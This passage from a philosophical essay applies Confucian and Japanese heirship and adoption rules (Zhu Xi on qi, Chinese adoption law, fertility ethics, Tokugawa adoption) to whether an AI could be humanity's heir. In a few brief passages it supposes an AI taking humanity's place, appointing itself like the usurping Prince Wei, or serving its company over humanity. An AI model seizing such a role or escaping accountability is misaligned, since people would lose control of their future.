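So it is not obvious what an offering to a great-grandfather could reach. In a passage Ahn translates, Zhu Xi replied that the ancestor's *qi* has its roots in the living descendant, who has the same *qi*, and that there is no object stored up in the emptiness for descendants to find. When the descendant sacrifices with complete sincerity and reverence, he summons the dispersed *qi* and it gathers where he is. One might compare this to a string that sounds when somebody plucks another tuned to the same pitch. Zhu Xi admitted that nobody can know whether the *qi* of a very remote ancestor still exists, but he thought that the shared *qi* made it possible to reach him.

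His pupil Chen Chun explained the procedure in a handbook translated into English as *Neo-Confucian Terms Explained*. Before a sacrifice, the ancients gave up meat for three days and pleasures for seven to concentrate their own spirit. As their spirit concentrated, so did the spirit they were sacrificing to. A stranger can fast just as strictly, but his *qi* is tuned to other people. Chen says that everything in the universe shares *qi* to some extent, but that ancestors and descendants share it far more closely. An upright spirit will therefore ignore the stranger's offering, while a disreputable one may come for the food but will give no blessing.

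Chen illustrates this with a story about a family in the Han dynasty. After their sacrifice, the man who had called down the spirits said he had seen something strange. An official in full robes had hung back and not dared to come in, while a half-naked figure with wild hair and a butcher's knife had marched up and taken the offering. The master of the house could not explain it. An elder could: the family had once had no heir and had adopted a butcher's son, who was now the master. He had invited his adoptive ancestors, and his real one came. (Chen credits the story to the Han scholar Dong Zhongshu, but it does not appear in the surviving text of Dong's book.)

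Nobody in the story doubts the master's sincerity. Chen makes the same point about the head of the Ji family, who presumed to sacrifice to Mount Tai, a right that belonged to his duke. However reverent he was, the mountain's spirit would not respond to him. An earlier scholar, Fan Zuyu, had said that where there is sincerity there is a spirit, and where there is none there is no spirit. Zhang 张 (2026), in *致神以诚*, argues that Zhu Xi believed the worshipper really does meet the spirit, and has reason to be sincere because there is someone to meet. On Zhang's account, Zhu Xi rejected the reading of Fan's saying in which a sacrifice is only a matter of the worshipper's state of mind.

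Zhu Xi also said that an ancestor's *qi* exists only when the descendant's *qi* exists. If he is right, the end of a line not only leaves the dead hungry but also destroys the only place where they could gather again. By extension, human extinction would put all the human dead out of reach at once, and no machine could help them. Zhu Xi never considered such a case, but this conclusion follows from his theory more directly than any argument for an AI heir does.

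The theory does not easily explain why a daughter's son should not be an heir, though. Some men without sons chose one, on the ground that he was closer in *qi* than a distant relative. Chen concedes that the kinship is close but says that this will not work because the surname is different. If *qi* decided the matter, a man's grandson ought to summon him better than a remote cousin could. The rule about surnames seems to have come first, and the theory had to fit it. Zhu Xi himself also made offerings to earlier thinkers unrelated to him.

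### Donor sperm, donor eggs and surrogates

Fertility treatment separates things that used to come together: the father's sperm, the mother's egg, the pregnancy and the upbringing. Modern Confucian writers have had to decide which of these makes a child part of the line.

Kong 孔 and Zhao 趙 (2011), in *輔助生殖技術應用的儒家倫理解讀*, require a genetic tie to the husband. They say that because Confucians cared above all that somebody should carry on the ancestral rites, the result of reproduction matters far more than the process, and a couple who use their own sperm and egg in a laboratory have done nothing wrong. They also accept a donated egg, since the child still has the husband's blood, but they reject donated sperm. They compare a child conceived that way to one the wife has had by another man, and say the family would hardly ever acknowledge such a child. They state that they are reporting traditional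 morality and leave aside whether its male bias is right.

Ip reaches nearly the same conclusion by asking what Confucian families did in the past when they had no son. They took concubines, and some illegally rented another man's wife until she had borne and weaned a child. Ip reasons that people who accepted these arrangements would welcome donated eggs and not object to surrogate mothers. But they never let a wife conceive by another man on her husband's behalf, so they would hesitate over donated sperm. Ip thinks that using sperm from a close male relative would raise the suspicion of incest, even though it carries the family's *qi*.

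Kong and Zhao are more critical of surrogacy. They accept that when a friend or relative carries the couple's own embryo without payment, the child belongs to the couple and the woman may even be acting generously. They still oppose the practice because she becomes a visible third party whose relation to the child nobody can define.

Both works reject cloning even though a clone has all of its original's genes, which is surprising if blood is what counts. Ip says that cloning might pass on a man's bloodline but lacks the union of male and female, *yin* and *yang*, from which Confucians thought every person comes. Kong and Zhao object that nobody could say whether the clone was the man's son or his brother, whereas an heir needs a definite place in the family.

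He Miao 賀苗 (2011), in *輔助生殖技術對傳統儒家倫理的挑戰與反思*, argues that in cases of assisted reproduction we should regard the people who raise the child as the real parents, mainly because this is better for the child. In He Miao's view, the duties of parents to bring up their children and of children to support their parents later are as much a part of the relationship as blood is. Rules that China's health ministry revised in 2003 likewise give children of fertility treatment the same rights and duties as other children, including the duty to support their parents. He Miao also describes a family that went by blood instead. In 1987, in the first Chinese legal dispute over artificial insemination, relatives treated a newborn as a bastard of impure blood, and the couple eventually divorced.

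He Miao has the better argument about parenthood. A child who grows up in a family should not lose his place in it because of a laboratory record. But this does not answer Chen Chun, whose butcher's son had presumably also grown up in the family and done his duty by it. On the strict account, someone can be a family's child in law and in affection and still be unable to summon its dead. A Confucian who sides with He Miao has to say either that the dead do not care about blood or that an heir's purpose is no longer to feed them. Ip notes that many young couples in Chinese cities accept donated sperm, partly because the one-child policy left them without nephews to adopt. These couples seem to have taken one of the two positions without needing a theory to justify it.

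Kong and Zhao also condemn single women and lesbian couples who have children with donated sperm, calling it immoral and irresponsible. They object partly because the tie to a husband is missing, but mainly because they think a child learns love and ritual from a mother and father together, and one parent cannot supply what two can. This is a weak objection to lesbian couples, because it concerns single parents and a lesbian couple is two people. Kong and Zhao do not discuss two men. If one of the men were the genetic father, the child would have his *qi* and would come from the union of a male and a female cell, so the strict account of descent would not rule out the child as his heir. Excluding the child would require a separate argument about what a family should look like.

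### A successor without an inherited body

None of these writers mentions AI, but their criteria are easy to apply to it. Kong and Zhao's test excludes an AI system because it has no body passed down from a parent. Its engineers contribute only their labour, and the millions of writers whose text it is trained on contribute only their words. Ip's test excludes it both because it has no bloodline and because no man and woman conceived it. He Miao's test does not require a blood tie, but it concerns human children whom a couple raise at home and who will look after them in old age. A company that trains a model and sells access to it does not obviously have that kind of relationship with the model.

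The strict account concerns single families, and humanity is not a family with a surname, so the rule would have to be about a wider kind. The Ming thinker Wang Tingxiang, whom *「種」とは何か* (Honma 本間, 2017) discusses, had a similar idea. Wang held that *qi* produces everything between heaven and earth, and that humans have the *qi* that makes them human while other things have their own. On this view, a computer is also made of *qi*, but an AI's *qi* is of the wrong sort and did not come from us. If humanity's "kind" is human beings in general, any surviving people could serve as its heirs, but the AI could not.

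AI could still help humanity continue its line by birth. Suppose machines kept frozen human embryos and brought them to birth after the last adults had died. The children would have bodies inherited from their parents, and if the result matters more than the process, humanity would have heirs by the strictest standard. The machines would have helped the line continue without becoming part of it. Kong and Zhao would still worry about who would raise the children.

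### If *qi* is bad physics

The obvious reply is that *qi* does not exist, at least not as Zhu Xi described it, and that a false theory cannot disqualify anyone. This doubt goes back at least to Tokugawa Japan, where the scholar Yamagata Bantō lamented that men as learned as Zhu Xi talked such nonsense about spirits (quoted in Koyasu 子安 1985, *陰陽の鬼神と祭祀の鬼神*). Even believers in *qi* disagreed about it. Hayashi 林, in *他者の死と私／私の死と他者*, notes that Wang Fuzhi attacked Zhu Xi's claim that *qi* perishes after death.

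Genes could take the place of *qi*. They pass from parents to children, and requiring them would exclude AI just as firmly. But they fit the old kinship rules poorly, because a mother contributes as much as a father, and a person inherits on average only about a thousandth of their genome from any one ancestor ten generations back. Any two humans, related or not, also share nearly all their DNA. Genes are therefore a better reason to require that humanity's heir be human than to require that the Gao family's heir be a Gao.

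The larger difficulty is that the genetic requirement lacks the purpose that *qi* gave to descent by blood. Blood mattered to Zhu Xi because it was how an offering reached the dead, and nobody thinks DNA carries offerings to them. The requirement may express a natural preference for our own kind, but a defender of AI successors need not share that preference.

The rule does not disappear with the theory, since the ghost story in the *Zuo Tradition* is far older than Zhu Xi's explanation of it. Sasaki's 佐々木 *「父子同氣」概念の成立時期について* has reopened the historical question of how old the idea of shared *qi* is. Without the theory, the rule needs some other support, and Confucius's remark about flattery is the best candidate. Chen Chun complained that people of his day were careless at their own ancestors' sacrifices and devout in front of spirits who had nothing to do with them. If everyone courts the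 powerful dead, nobody is left to honour the ordinary dead, which is a good reason for families to look after their own and does not depend on *qi*. It has little force as an objection to AI, because an AI that honoured the human dead would not be neglecting ancestors of its own. Confucius's charge of flattery would apply only if the AI performed the honours to please somebody, which is a real possibility for a commercial product.

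The debt of gratitude also remains, because people owe something to those who gave them life, whatever life turns out to consist of. Zengzi's remark about the body does not depend on a theory of spirits. An AI could owe humans its existence in a looser sense, but it lacks the particular debt that comes with a body and the duty to keep that body whole and pass it on.

A Confucian who gives up the idea of *qi* still has a reason to prefer human heirs, but no longer has proof that only they can do an heir's work. This Confucian must then rely on Fan Zuyu's saying more than Zhu Xi wanted to. If sincerity is enough, an AI's lack of a human body no longer rules it out, and the question is whether it can be sincere.

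### If AI consists of human traces

The other reply is that heirs must indeed carry something of their ancestors, and that AI does. Since language models learn from human writing, one might say that they have inherited the human mind but not the human body. No Confucian source makes this argument. Yulgok comes closest to supporting it. He thought that upbringing and sincere effort, as well as birth, determine the quality of a person's *qi*. Ahn concludes that descendants resemble their ancestors in spirit "by nature and nurture". If nurture accounts for part of this resemblance, perhaps a being that humans had formed entirely by nurture could count as kin.

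Yulgok does not go nearly so far. He is explaining how people can improve the constitution they inherited from their parents, and he says only humans can do this, because their hearts are empty and clear. He also appeals to shared spirit to explain how descendants reach ancestors whose *qi* has completely dispersed. The principle of the relationship remains, and the living supply the *qi* that the dead lack, but an AI would have none of the right *qi* to supply.

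Ahn gives the example of somebody who comes across the footprints of a child who has fallen into a well. That person may feel pity for the child, though the child is nowhere in sight, because the footprints connect them to the child. In the same way, a letter or a recording can bring a dead grandmother to mind, and an AI that had absorbed such things might be in a good position to know who the dead were. But footprints are not the child's offspring, and an AI does not descend from people just because it contains their traces, any more than a library does.

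The butcher's son is the hardest case for this reply. He was not born into his adoptive family, but they raised him, and he would have learned their manners and rites. Yet when he stood at their altar as master of the house, the ghost with the knife came. If a lifetime of human upbringing could not make a human the heir of another family, reading a great deal of human text would not make a machine the heir of humanity.

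Someone who finds the butcher story merely cruel, as an adopted child well might, can reject it and let formation count. An heir would then have to carry something that came from the dead themselves. This requirement is much weaker than birth, but a machine intelligence from another star would still fail it, however reverently it behaved. Present language models would pass, though not as heirs of anyone in particular. The elder could tell the master of the house whose son he was, whereas a model draws on so many writers that the traces they left in it could connect it only with humanity at large, and much more with those who wrote a lot than with the billions who left nothing in writing.

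## Adopted heirs in China

Ritual and law both allowed a Chinese man without a son to adopt another man's son as his heir, but the boy had to share his surname. Under that rule, the butcher's son in Chen Chun's story should never have stood at the altar. Other rules set which boy had priority, who made the choice, and what the boy then owed his new father.

### Finding the right boy

In 1856 a man named Chengdie, who had no sons, adopted Dekeng, one of his brother Sendie's three sons. The World of Chinese's *The Challenges of Adoption in Imperial China* describes the contract, which the historian Madeleine Zelin translated. Chengdie paid fourteen silver dollars in "milk money" for the boy, and other family members witnessed the contract. A son in Dekeng's position could expect to look after his new father in old age and to make the offerings after the father's death.

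An ordinance from the first year of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), which the Qing kept, set the order in which a man without a son looked for an heir. He turned first to his brothers' sons, then to his cousins' sons, starting with the closest cousins, and only if there were none to distant kin and others of the same surname. The heir had to belong to the generation below the man's own because he was to become his son. Adopting a cousin or a great-nephew would have confused everyone's place in the family.

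The boy's own father also had to be able to spare him. In the *Ceremonials*, one of the Confucian ritual classics, a younger son may become another man's heir, but the son who will succeed his own father may not. In the 1770s the Qing relaxed this rule for brothers who had only one son between them, letting him be heir to both.

Shared *qi* was one reason for adopting within the surname, and land was another. The World of Chinese cites the anthropologist James Watson, who found that many lineages, especially in the south, were in effect joint corporations with large common holdings. An outsider adopted as heir would have gained a claim to those holdings. Families also worried that an adopted child would be torn between two sets of parents.

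Under the Tang code, an adopted son who abandoned adoptive parents with no other son faced two years of penal servitude. He could return to his birth parents if his adoptive parents later had a son, or if his birth parents were left without one. The second exception meant that adoption did not have to end one family's line to continue another's. The Ming ordinance protected the adopted heir's inheritance. If a man fathered a son after appointing an heir, he had to divide the property equally between the two.

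### A change of father

The classical statement of what adoption did to a person is in the *Gongyang*, an early commentary on the *Spring and Autumn Annals* that looks for moral judgements in the chronicle's wording. The *Annals* is a terse chronicle of the state of Lu, traditionally credited to Confucius. An entry for 576 BCE records the death of a nobleman under the name Zhong Yingqi, although as a duke's grandson he should have been Gongsun Yingqi. The *Gongyang* explains that he had become heir to his elder brother, and that whoever becomes a man's heir is his son. Yingqi's own father therefore became his grandfather, which made Yingqi a duke's great-grandson. People in that position took their surname from their grandfather's courtesy name (the name a man received on coming of age), so Yingqi took the surname Zhong from his new grandfather.

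The brother, Guifu, had needed an heir because he was in exile. He had plotted against the three great families of Lu, and they drove out his kin while he was away on a mission. In the *Zuo Tradition* passage that Kotera quotes, Guifu hears the news on the road home. He puts up a curtained altar, delivers his report to his deputy because he can no longer deliver it at court, wails for his dead duke, and flees to Qi. According to the *Gongyang*, the people of Lu gradually grew sorry that he had no heir and gave him Yingqi.

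He Xiu, the leading Han dynasty commentator on the *Gongyang*, objected that a man cannot be his own brother's heir because this would disorder the generations. Later law also barred a man from becoming his brother's heir, but it kept the principle that an appointed heir becomes a son and doesn't merely perform a son's duties.

The *Ceremonials* puts the principle into practice through its mourning rules. A son mourned his father into the third year, in the coarsest unhemmed hemp. An appointed heir owed this mourning to the man who had adopted him, and mourned his birth parents for only one year. The text explains that nobody wears the heaviest mourning twice. It still calls the birth parents his father and mother, but it gives the adoptive father precedence.

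The World of Chinese ends its account of adoption with Mencius's remark that Heaven gives creatures a single root. In the original passage, 3A5, he is arguing with a follower of Mozi, a rival philosopher who taught people to care for everyone's parents alike. Mencius thought this would give a person two roots. The mourning rule addresses the same concern, since the adopted heir replaces one root with another instead of having both.

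In the *Ceremonials*, an adopted son becomes heir to the senior line of the kin group, which must not end because it holds the whole group together. A younger brother's branch could die out, so not every childless man was entitled to an heir. Appointing an heir for any man without a son became normal only later, and by then people were quoting Mencius as though he had meant every household.

The most famous quarrel about changing fathers began in 1521, when the Zhengde Emperor died childless and his cousin took the throne as the Jiajing Emperor. To keep the succession running from father to son, officials wanted the new emperor to become the adopted son of his uncle, who had been dead for sixteen years. He refused to perform the rites this required, and his supporters argued that inheriting the throne did not make him his uncle's son. He eventually gave his own dead father the title of emperor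 and an imperial tomb, and executed or banished courtiers who disagreed. His uncle's line had chosen an heir in the proper way but still had no son, because the heir had become too powerful for anyone to hold him to the terms.

### Heirs for the dead

Ordinary families also appointed heirs for men who had already died. Judges of the Song dynasty (960–1279) left the choice to the dead man's widow if she was alive. If she had died too, the nearest senior relatives chose, and the heir received only part of the estate, which must have given relatives less reason to make a favourite nephew a rich man's heir. The Ming ordinance gave the widow less freedom. She could inherit her husband's share if she did not remarry, but she had to go through the head of the lineage to find an heir of the right generation.

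A dead man could also be promised an heir who was not yet born. The Tongzhi Emperor died in 1875 without a son, and his mother, the Empress Dowager Cixi, put his cousin on the throne as the Guangxu Emperor. She had Guangxu adopted as a son of Tongzhi's late father, which kept the throne within one line but made Guangxu Tongzhi's brother, not his son. The court therefore promised that a future son of Guangxu would become Tongzhi's heir. Guangxu never had a son, so in 1908 the court made his young nephew Puyi heir to both men. Puyi had no children either.

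Under these arrangements, a man could be given an heir after his death without having met him or even agreed to have one. But someone with the standing to choose an heir had to outlive him, and there had to be a living candidate, or at least the prospect of one.

### Heirs by merit and by bargain

In the noble families of the *Zuo Tradition*, heirship can look like a post that others hand out. The clearest example is Bao Guo, whom the people of Qi called back to head the Bao family because he had served another house loyally. The story of how he became known for loyalty also involves an appointment. The house he served was choosing a steward by divination, and the result favoured Kuang Juxu, who gave Bao Guo the post and the town of a hundred households that came with it. When the head of the house pointed out that the luck had been his, Kuang Juxu asked what could be luckier than giving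 the post to someone loyal and good.

Others treated the position as something to trade. In 516 BCE agents from Lu approached Gao Yi, who served a powerful minister of Qi, and offered to make him heir of the Gao family and give him five thousand measures of grain if he got a bribe to his master. Careful men appointed an heir before travelling. A steward in Song advised his lord, Yue Qi, to do so before going on a mission to Jin, so that the house would survive. Yue Qi presented his son to the duke and set out. Jin arrested him, and he never came home. When the state of Wu decided to take Zifu Jingbo of Lu away as a prisoner in 482 BCE, he told his captors he had already appointed an heir and could leave whenever they liked.

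Kotera compares these stories with bronze inscriptions and the oldest poems, where *hou* are simply the blood descendants who will keep up the sacrifices. In the *Zuo Tradition*, blood no longer guarantees a family its heirs. Speakers say a man will have them because of his virtue or loyalty, or lose them because he lacks reverence. Kotera suspects much of this is later moralising. He connects it with the growth of counties, whose governors did not automatically pass their posts to their sons, and notes that the moral vocabulary is close to that of the *Mencius*. If he is right, the stories are doubtful evidence for how nobles behaved in the seventh century BCE, but fairly good evidence for what *hou* suggested to readers around Mencius's time.

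Merit still decided only between kinsmen, as it had for Bao Guo. The *Guliang* does not allow even that for rulers. *穀梁伝の思想* (Noma 野間, 1998) explains how it treats an entry for 719 BCE, in which "the people of Wei" set up a prince as their lord. The commentary takes "people" to mean that he had wide support, and infers that he was worthy. It still condemns the choice, because a lord's place should go to the rightful heir, not the worthiest man. The Bao story gives some support to the view that AI systems should inherit because they will be wiser or kinder than people, but only if AI already counts as kin.

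### Boys of another surname

Under the Tang code, a man who adopted a boy of another surname received a year of penal servitude, and the man who gave the boy away received fifty blows of the light stick. The official commentary's reason is that such a boy is not of the same kind. Adopting a girl carried no penalty, since she would not have continued the line. Under the Ming and Qing codes, each man received sixty blows of the heavy stick, and the boy went back to his own family. The penalty was the same for choosing an heir of the right surname from the wrong generation.

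Lineages copied the law into their own rules. The World of Chinese quotes the instructions of the Liu clan of Anhui, from about 1870, which set a penalty of sixty blows for anyone who "tinges the purity of our lineage" by adopting an outsider. The same penalty applied to a father who gave his son to a family with another surname, and to anyone who confused the order of generations.

Families often broke these rules. In *Getting an Heir*, Waltner (1990) studied the late Ming and early Qing through medical and ritual texts, law codes, local histories, biographies and fiction. She found that adoption across surnames was relatively common and that some writers defended it despite official condemnation. This doesn't prove the defenders right, since some adopters probably accepted the rule but had no nephew to adopt. Still, these adopters cared about having an heir and preferred an outsider to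 none.

Ming law also made it an offence to take in a foster son of another surname "so as to confuse the lineage", but not merely to keep such a boy in the household. Ming and Qing rules also protected foster sons, and sons-in-law who had moved in, if the man who had taken them in was fond of them. The appointed heir could not drive them out, and they received some of the property. A foster son could therefore be loved and provided for in the house all his life without becoming the heir.

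A family with daughters and no sons could still get heirs, though, by bringing in a resident son-in-law to marry one of the daughters, whose children then took her surname. Local officials sometimes had to step in when the husband threatened to take the children back to his own family. By blood, these children were only a daughter's sons, whom Chen Chun would have rejected as heirs. Unlike other daughters' sons, they had the family's name and grew up in its house.

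The other exception was for abandoned infants. Under the Tang code, anyone could adopt an abandoned child aged three or under, whatever its surname, and the child took the adopter's surname. According to the commentary, this was allowed because the child would otherwise die. Parents who had lost a child rather than abandoned it could reclaim it and pay for its nursing.

Whether such a child could be an heir depended on the dynasty. The Tang rule does not address this. Thirteenth-century Song judges cited a rule that gave a registered foundling the same legal position as a son by birth. The Ming repeated the Tang wording, and a note in the Qing code added that a man could not make the foundling his heir just because he had no son.

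Abandoned children became a larger concern under the Ming and Qing. *In Absence and from Transference* (2021) describes efforts to help them, which grew partly out of alarm at infanticide, especially of girls. These efforts changed how adoption worked and created new kinds of adoptive ties. They also let Chinese and foreign benefactors impose their own values on children who had no family to object.

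### How Zeng was extinguished

The harshest judgement on outside heirs concerns a small state called Zeng. The *Annals* entry for 567 BCE records only that the people of Ju extinguished it. The *Zuo Tradition* treats this as an ordinary conquest. Zeng had relied on the gifts it gave for protection, and Jin later asked why Lu had let it perish.

The *Guliang* denies that there was a conquest. When a state of the Chinese heartland falls, it reasons, the chronicle should give the day, but here it gives only the season, so "extinguished" must have some other meaning. In this reading, Zeng set up someone of a different surname to preside over its sacrifices, and this is the way to extinction. The commentary adds that a house can already be gone, or a state already extinguished, without its people knowing it.

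This kind of reading is typical of the commentary. Noma discusses an earlier entry, "Liang perished", which names no attacker. The *Guliang* concludes that Liang destroyed itself: its ruler gave himself up to wine and women, his ministers deserted him, and his people turned to banditry. The Zeng entry, by contrast, does name an attacker, so a reader who accepts the *Guliang*'s explanation has to believe that nobody attacked.

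The *Gongyang*, commenting on the year before, also has Zeng taking an heir from Ju. He Xiu adds that the heir was the grandson of Zeng's ruler through a daughter who had married into Ju. But this is weak confirmation of the *Guliang*'s account, since Noma argues that whoever composed the *Guliang* knew the *Gongyang* and wrote with it in view. The *Zuo Tradition* also reports that Zeng rebelled and went over to Lu in 538 BCE because a new ruler of Ju had treated it badly. That is easier to understand if Ju had conquered Zeng, in which case the outside heir may never have existed.

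People still believed in him and cited him in real disputes. Jia Chong, one of the most powerful ministers of the Jin dynasty, died in 282 CE with no living son, and his widow had their daughter's son continue his line. The dynasty's official history records the protest of a court scholar, Qin Xiu. Citing Zeng, he argued that the sage who wrote the *Annals* surely knew that a daughter's son is close kin, but that such a boy and his grandfather are still not son and father. He proposed a posthumous name for Jia Chong that meant a man who throws the rules into confusion, but the emperor refused it. The emperor had already approved the heir because he considered Jia Chong's services exceptional, and had ordered that nobody with lesser claims should treat the case as a precedent.

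### If "human" is the surname

Applying these rules to AI is an inference, since they were not written with machines in mind. The obvious way is to treat humanity as one kin group and "human" as its surname, which makes an AI successor an outside heir. On the *Guliang* reading of Zeng, if that heir took over the line, humanity would be extinguished without a war or a massacre, perhaps some time before anybody noticed. This would be true even if courts and universities went on working and the AI kept every anniversary that humans had kept.

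The order of search gives a similar result, since any surviving humans would come before any AI, however little they had in common with the dead. If a few hundred settlers on a distant moon had forgotten nearly everything about Earth, and an AI remembered all of it, the settlers would still be the heirs, perverse as that may seem. Qin Xiu made the same point about the daughter's son when he argued that being close to the dead man does not qualify someone to be his heir.

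A defender of AI heirs can best reply by citing the foundling rule, which let the law overlook a child's origin if he came early enough, had no other family and took the name. An AI system meets these conditions better than the butcher's son did. It is shaped by human language from the beginning, it has no ancestors of its own to desert us for, and we could give it our name. If the surname stands for being human, the exception for children of other surnames would extend to beings that aren't human.

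The Song rule is hard to apply to AI because it existed to save a child who would otherwise die, and the Qing note stopped men from using it to get an heir. People who build an AI in order to have a successor are creating an heir, not rescuing one. The rule also assumed that the foundling would grow into a full member of the family, who would marry, mourn and be mourned, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI. Still, the Song rule is a precedent for treating upbringing as enough, and there is good reason to find it more humane than the Qing note.

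Giving the AI our name would do little by itself. When a resident son-in-law gave the family a grandson, the boy had its name because he belonged to the house and owed it a son's duties. The World of Chinese reports that the law generally stopped foster parents from changing a ward's surname, so the state evidently thought a name too important to give every child in the house.

Mourning is a more probing test, because it shows which father comes first. Dekeng became Chengdie's son only when Sendie gave him up. A company that trains an AI, owns it and sells its services has not given it up to humanity, and an AI that put its company's interests first would be like an adopted heir who wore the heaviest mourning for his birth father. Like the foundlings' benefactors, the AI's makers would also be free to impose their own values on it, because it would have no family to object.

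Even if the company did give it up, the Jiajing Emperor's case suggests a further difficulty. The law could punish an ordinary adopted son who abandoned his new parents, but no official could punish an emperor. An AI that had taken humanity's place would be at least as hard to hold to its promises, so people would have to make sure it wanted to keep those promises before it inherited anything.

Knowing a great deal about us would not be enough to make an AI our heir either. Kotera quotes a story about Ji Tan, an envoy from Jin, whose side told the king of Zhou that Jin had never received ritual vessels from the royal house. From memory, the king listed many gifts to Jin, including a captured drum, a great chariot and a suit of armour. He then reminded Ji Tan that his family got its surname from an ancestor who had kept Jin's records. After the envoy left, the king remarked that Ji Tan could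 recite the records but had forgotten his ancestor, and predicted that he would have no heir. The remark was harsh and not very accurate, since the king plainly remembered the records better than Ji Tan did. An AI could recite far more than either man, but to be an heir it would also have to regard the people in the records as its own dead and owe them something.

The position of foster son suits AI much better than that of heir. An old man could leave the ancestral altar to a dull nephew and still make sure the clever foster son kept his room and some of the property. People who think AI systems may one day deserve consideration, but who want humans to inherit the future, could accept a similar arrangement. But it works only while there is a kinsman to inherit. If none could be found, the foster son still did not become heir under the Ming and Qing codes, and the household was extinct.

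### Who could appoint it?

An eligible boy became an heir only when someone with the right to choose had chosen him. Depending on the case, that right belonged to the childless man, his widow, the senior relatives, the people of his state or the emperor. All of them except the man himself could choose after his death. Humanity would leave no such survivors, so it would have to choose its heir in advance, as Yue Qi and Zifu Jingbo did before setting out.

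It is hard to see who could name an AI as heir on everyone's behalf. Sutton's first premise was that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole. A government or company that named an AI as its heir could give away at most its own line. A treaty ratified by every country would come closer, but it would still bind people who had voted against it and children who had not voted. Under Chinese rules, the living could not give up a line just because they were tired of it, since it belonged to the ancestors too.

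The commentaries on the *Annals* disagree about whether someone without the proper authority may act in an emergency. In 658 BCE, after invaders had overrun the state of Wei, Duke Huan of Qi, the strongest lord of the day, had a new capital built for it. In Noma's comparison, the *Guliang* holds that only the Son of Heaven (the Zhou king) may establish a lord, so the duke's act was benevolent but not permissible. The *Gongyang* agrees that lords have no such right, but praises the duke for restoring a state that had perished, on the grounds that when there is no effective king, a lord with the strength to rescue another may do so.

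The *Gongyang* view is more sensible for a world without a king. It would justify a government or company acting without anyone's permission in order to keep humanity alive. But Duke Huan gave Wei back to its own ruling house instead of installing a stranger, so his example doesn't support anyone who would use an emergency to appoint an AI.

An AI might also appoint itself. In 541 BCE Prince Wei of Chu visited his sick nephew, the king, strangled him, and killed the king's two sons. Chu then sent an envoy to announce the death in Zheng, and a nobleman named Wu Ju asked the envoy how he would describe the successor. The envoy had planned to say "our minister Wei", but Wu Ju told him to say that Wei was the eldest of King Gong's sons. This was true, and it traced the prince's claim to the murdered king's grandfather, so the announcement did not have to explain what had happened to the king's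 own heirs.

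## Outside heirs in Tokugawa Japan

Chinese law forbade a man to make a boy of another surname his heir, but families in Japan commonly did so. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, men with no blood tie to a family took its name, became its head and performed the rites for its dead. Japanese Confucians knew that this broke Zhu Xi's rules, and some argued that it did the dead no good, but most Japanese continued the practice.

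### The house and its head

The shoguns ruled through some two hundred regional lords, called daimyo. The samurai, or warrior class, and their families made up about 7 percent of the population. Samurai held the public offices and lived on stipends, which had become largely hereditary by the eighteenth century.

The Japanese word for a family was *ie*, or house. *What Is a Family?* (Berry and Yonemoto, 2019) explains that it could mean the building, the relatives who lived there, or everyone who worked for the family, such as a merchant's clerks. In its narrowest sense it meant a line that joined the living to their ancestors and to descendants not yet born. The house had a name, property, an occupation and its own dead, and its members hoped it would outlast them.

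The house had one head at a time. He had to honour the ancestors, protect the property, keep the family's business going and provide a successor. He often retired so that his successor could take over smoothly. The successor's brothers and sisters usually left when he married. A younger son might found a branch of the house, go out to work, or become the heir of a family that had no son.

Headship was therefore more like an office than a birthright. Warrior families had begun to leave everything to a single male successor in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, when they needed to concentrate their resources against military rivals. They also needed good leaders, so they would choose an able younger son or an adopted man over an eldest son who would lead poorly. A family with a daughter could adopt her husband, who took the family's name and became its next head. In China, a resident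 son-in-law might father the next heir but did not become the heir himself.

Drixler (2019), in *Imagined Communities of the Living and the Dead*, describes the eighteenth-century village house as a community of living and dead members held together by Buddhist services for the dead. The priests who performed those services were seldom relatives, so people were used to strangers looking after their ancestors. This may help explain why outside heirs caused so little alarm. Drixler finds that devotion to continuing the house grew throughout the period but never became universal. In some villages, families with this devotion were still a minority in 1880.

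### How often families adopted

Yonemoto (2019), in *Adoption and the Maintenance of the Early Modern Elite*, compares Japan with China and Korea and concludes that Japanese families adopted "in an exceptionally free and unregulated manner". Her figures for the ruling classes show how often an adopted heir took over:

| Group | Share of successions |
|---|---|
| Ming and Qing emperors | 0% |
| Korean kings (Yi dynasty) | 4% |
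| Qing nobility | 6.5% |
| Korean aristocracy (Yi dynasty) | 19% |
| Japanese warrior houses, 17th century | 17% |
| Japanese warrior houses, 18th century | 27% |
| Tokugawa shoguns | 28% |

The figure for the shoguns represents only four successions out of fourteen, and all four men came from branches of the Tokugawa family. The figures for warrior houses are better evidence because they come from Tsubouchi Reiko's research on 10,665 successions in six domains.

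Korean aristocrats adopted about as often as Japanese warriors did in the seventeenth century, but the two groups differed in whom they adopted. From the seventeenth century, the Koreans looked for heirs among relatives in the male line. Among the Japanese warriors, sons-in-law made up 41 percent of adopted heirs in the seventeenth century and 30 percent in the eighteenth. In three domains whose records distinguish relatives from outsiders among the other adopted heirs, outsiders clearly outnumbered relatives.

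Warrior families usually adopted because they had no son at home. Some had never had a son, and others had given theirs to other houses. The Sakakibara, a rich daimyo family, had once set up younger sons in branch houses. When money ran short in the late eighteenth century, the head of the family placed six of his sons as heirs in other houses, and his next two successors placed two and four of theirs. A family that did this could be left without an heir if the son it had kept died.

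Yonemoto also describes families that adopted an heir even though they had a son. In Hagi domain, about half of the warrior houses with only one son sent him to another house and made a son-in-law heir in his place. That figure probably covers only houses that took in a son-in-law, because eldest sons were still the usual heirs. An adopted heir often brought a dowry, and he arrived as a youth or a grown man, when his new family could judge what sort of household head he would be.

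Adoption also made life easier for some wives. The scholar Kaibara Ekiken wrote in 1713 that a man whose wife was kind and well behaved but could not have children might adopt a relative's child instead of divorcing her. Ekiken recommended adopting from relatives, not outsiders, but a family that could get an heir elsewhere had less reason to blame the wife.

Villagers adopted for the same purpose. Kumon (2024), in *Adoption, Inheritance, and Wealth Inequality in Pre-industrial Japan and Western Europe*, used village censuses that lords had ordered to help enforce a ban on Christianity. The data on landownership cover 584 villages. Households with more land than average had a 20 percent chance of having no son by birth, yet they rarely died out. Poorer households sometimes did, presumably because few young men wanted to inherit so little. To check that the lack of a son led families to adopt,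 Kumon used the sex of the first child, which affects a family's chance of having a son but is a matter of luck and doesn't reflect the family's wealth or plans.

In England, by contrast, elite male lines failed 20 to 30 percent of the time. Their land went to other families through wills or daughters, and rich daughters tended to marry rich men. Kumon estimates that about a quarter of the land passed to another line this way in each generation, whereas household extinction in Japanese villages redistributed only about 10 percent in a century. The difference goes back to the fourth century, when the Church began to preach against adoption. Ancient Greeks and Romans had adopted heirs much as the Japanese did.

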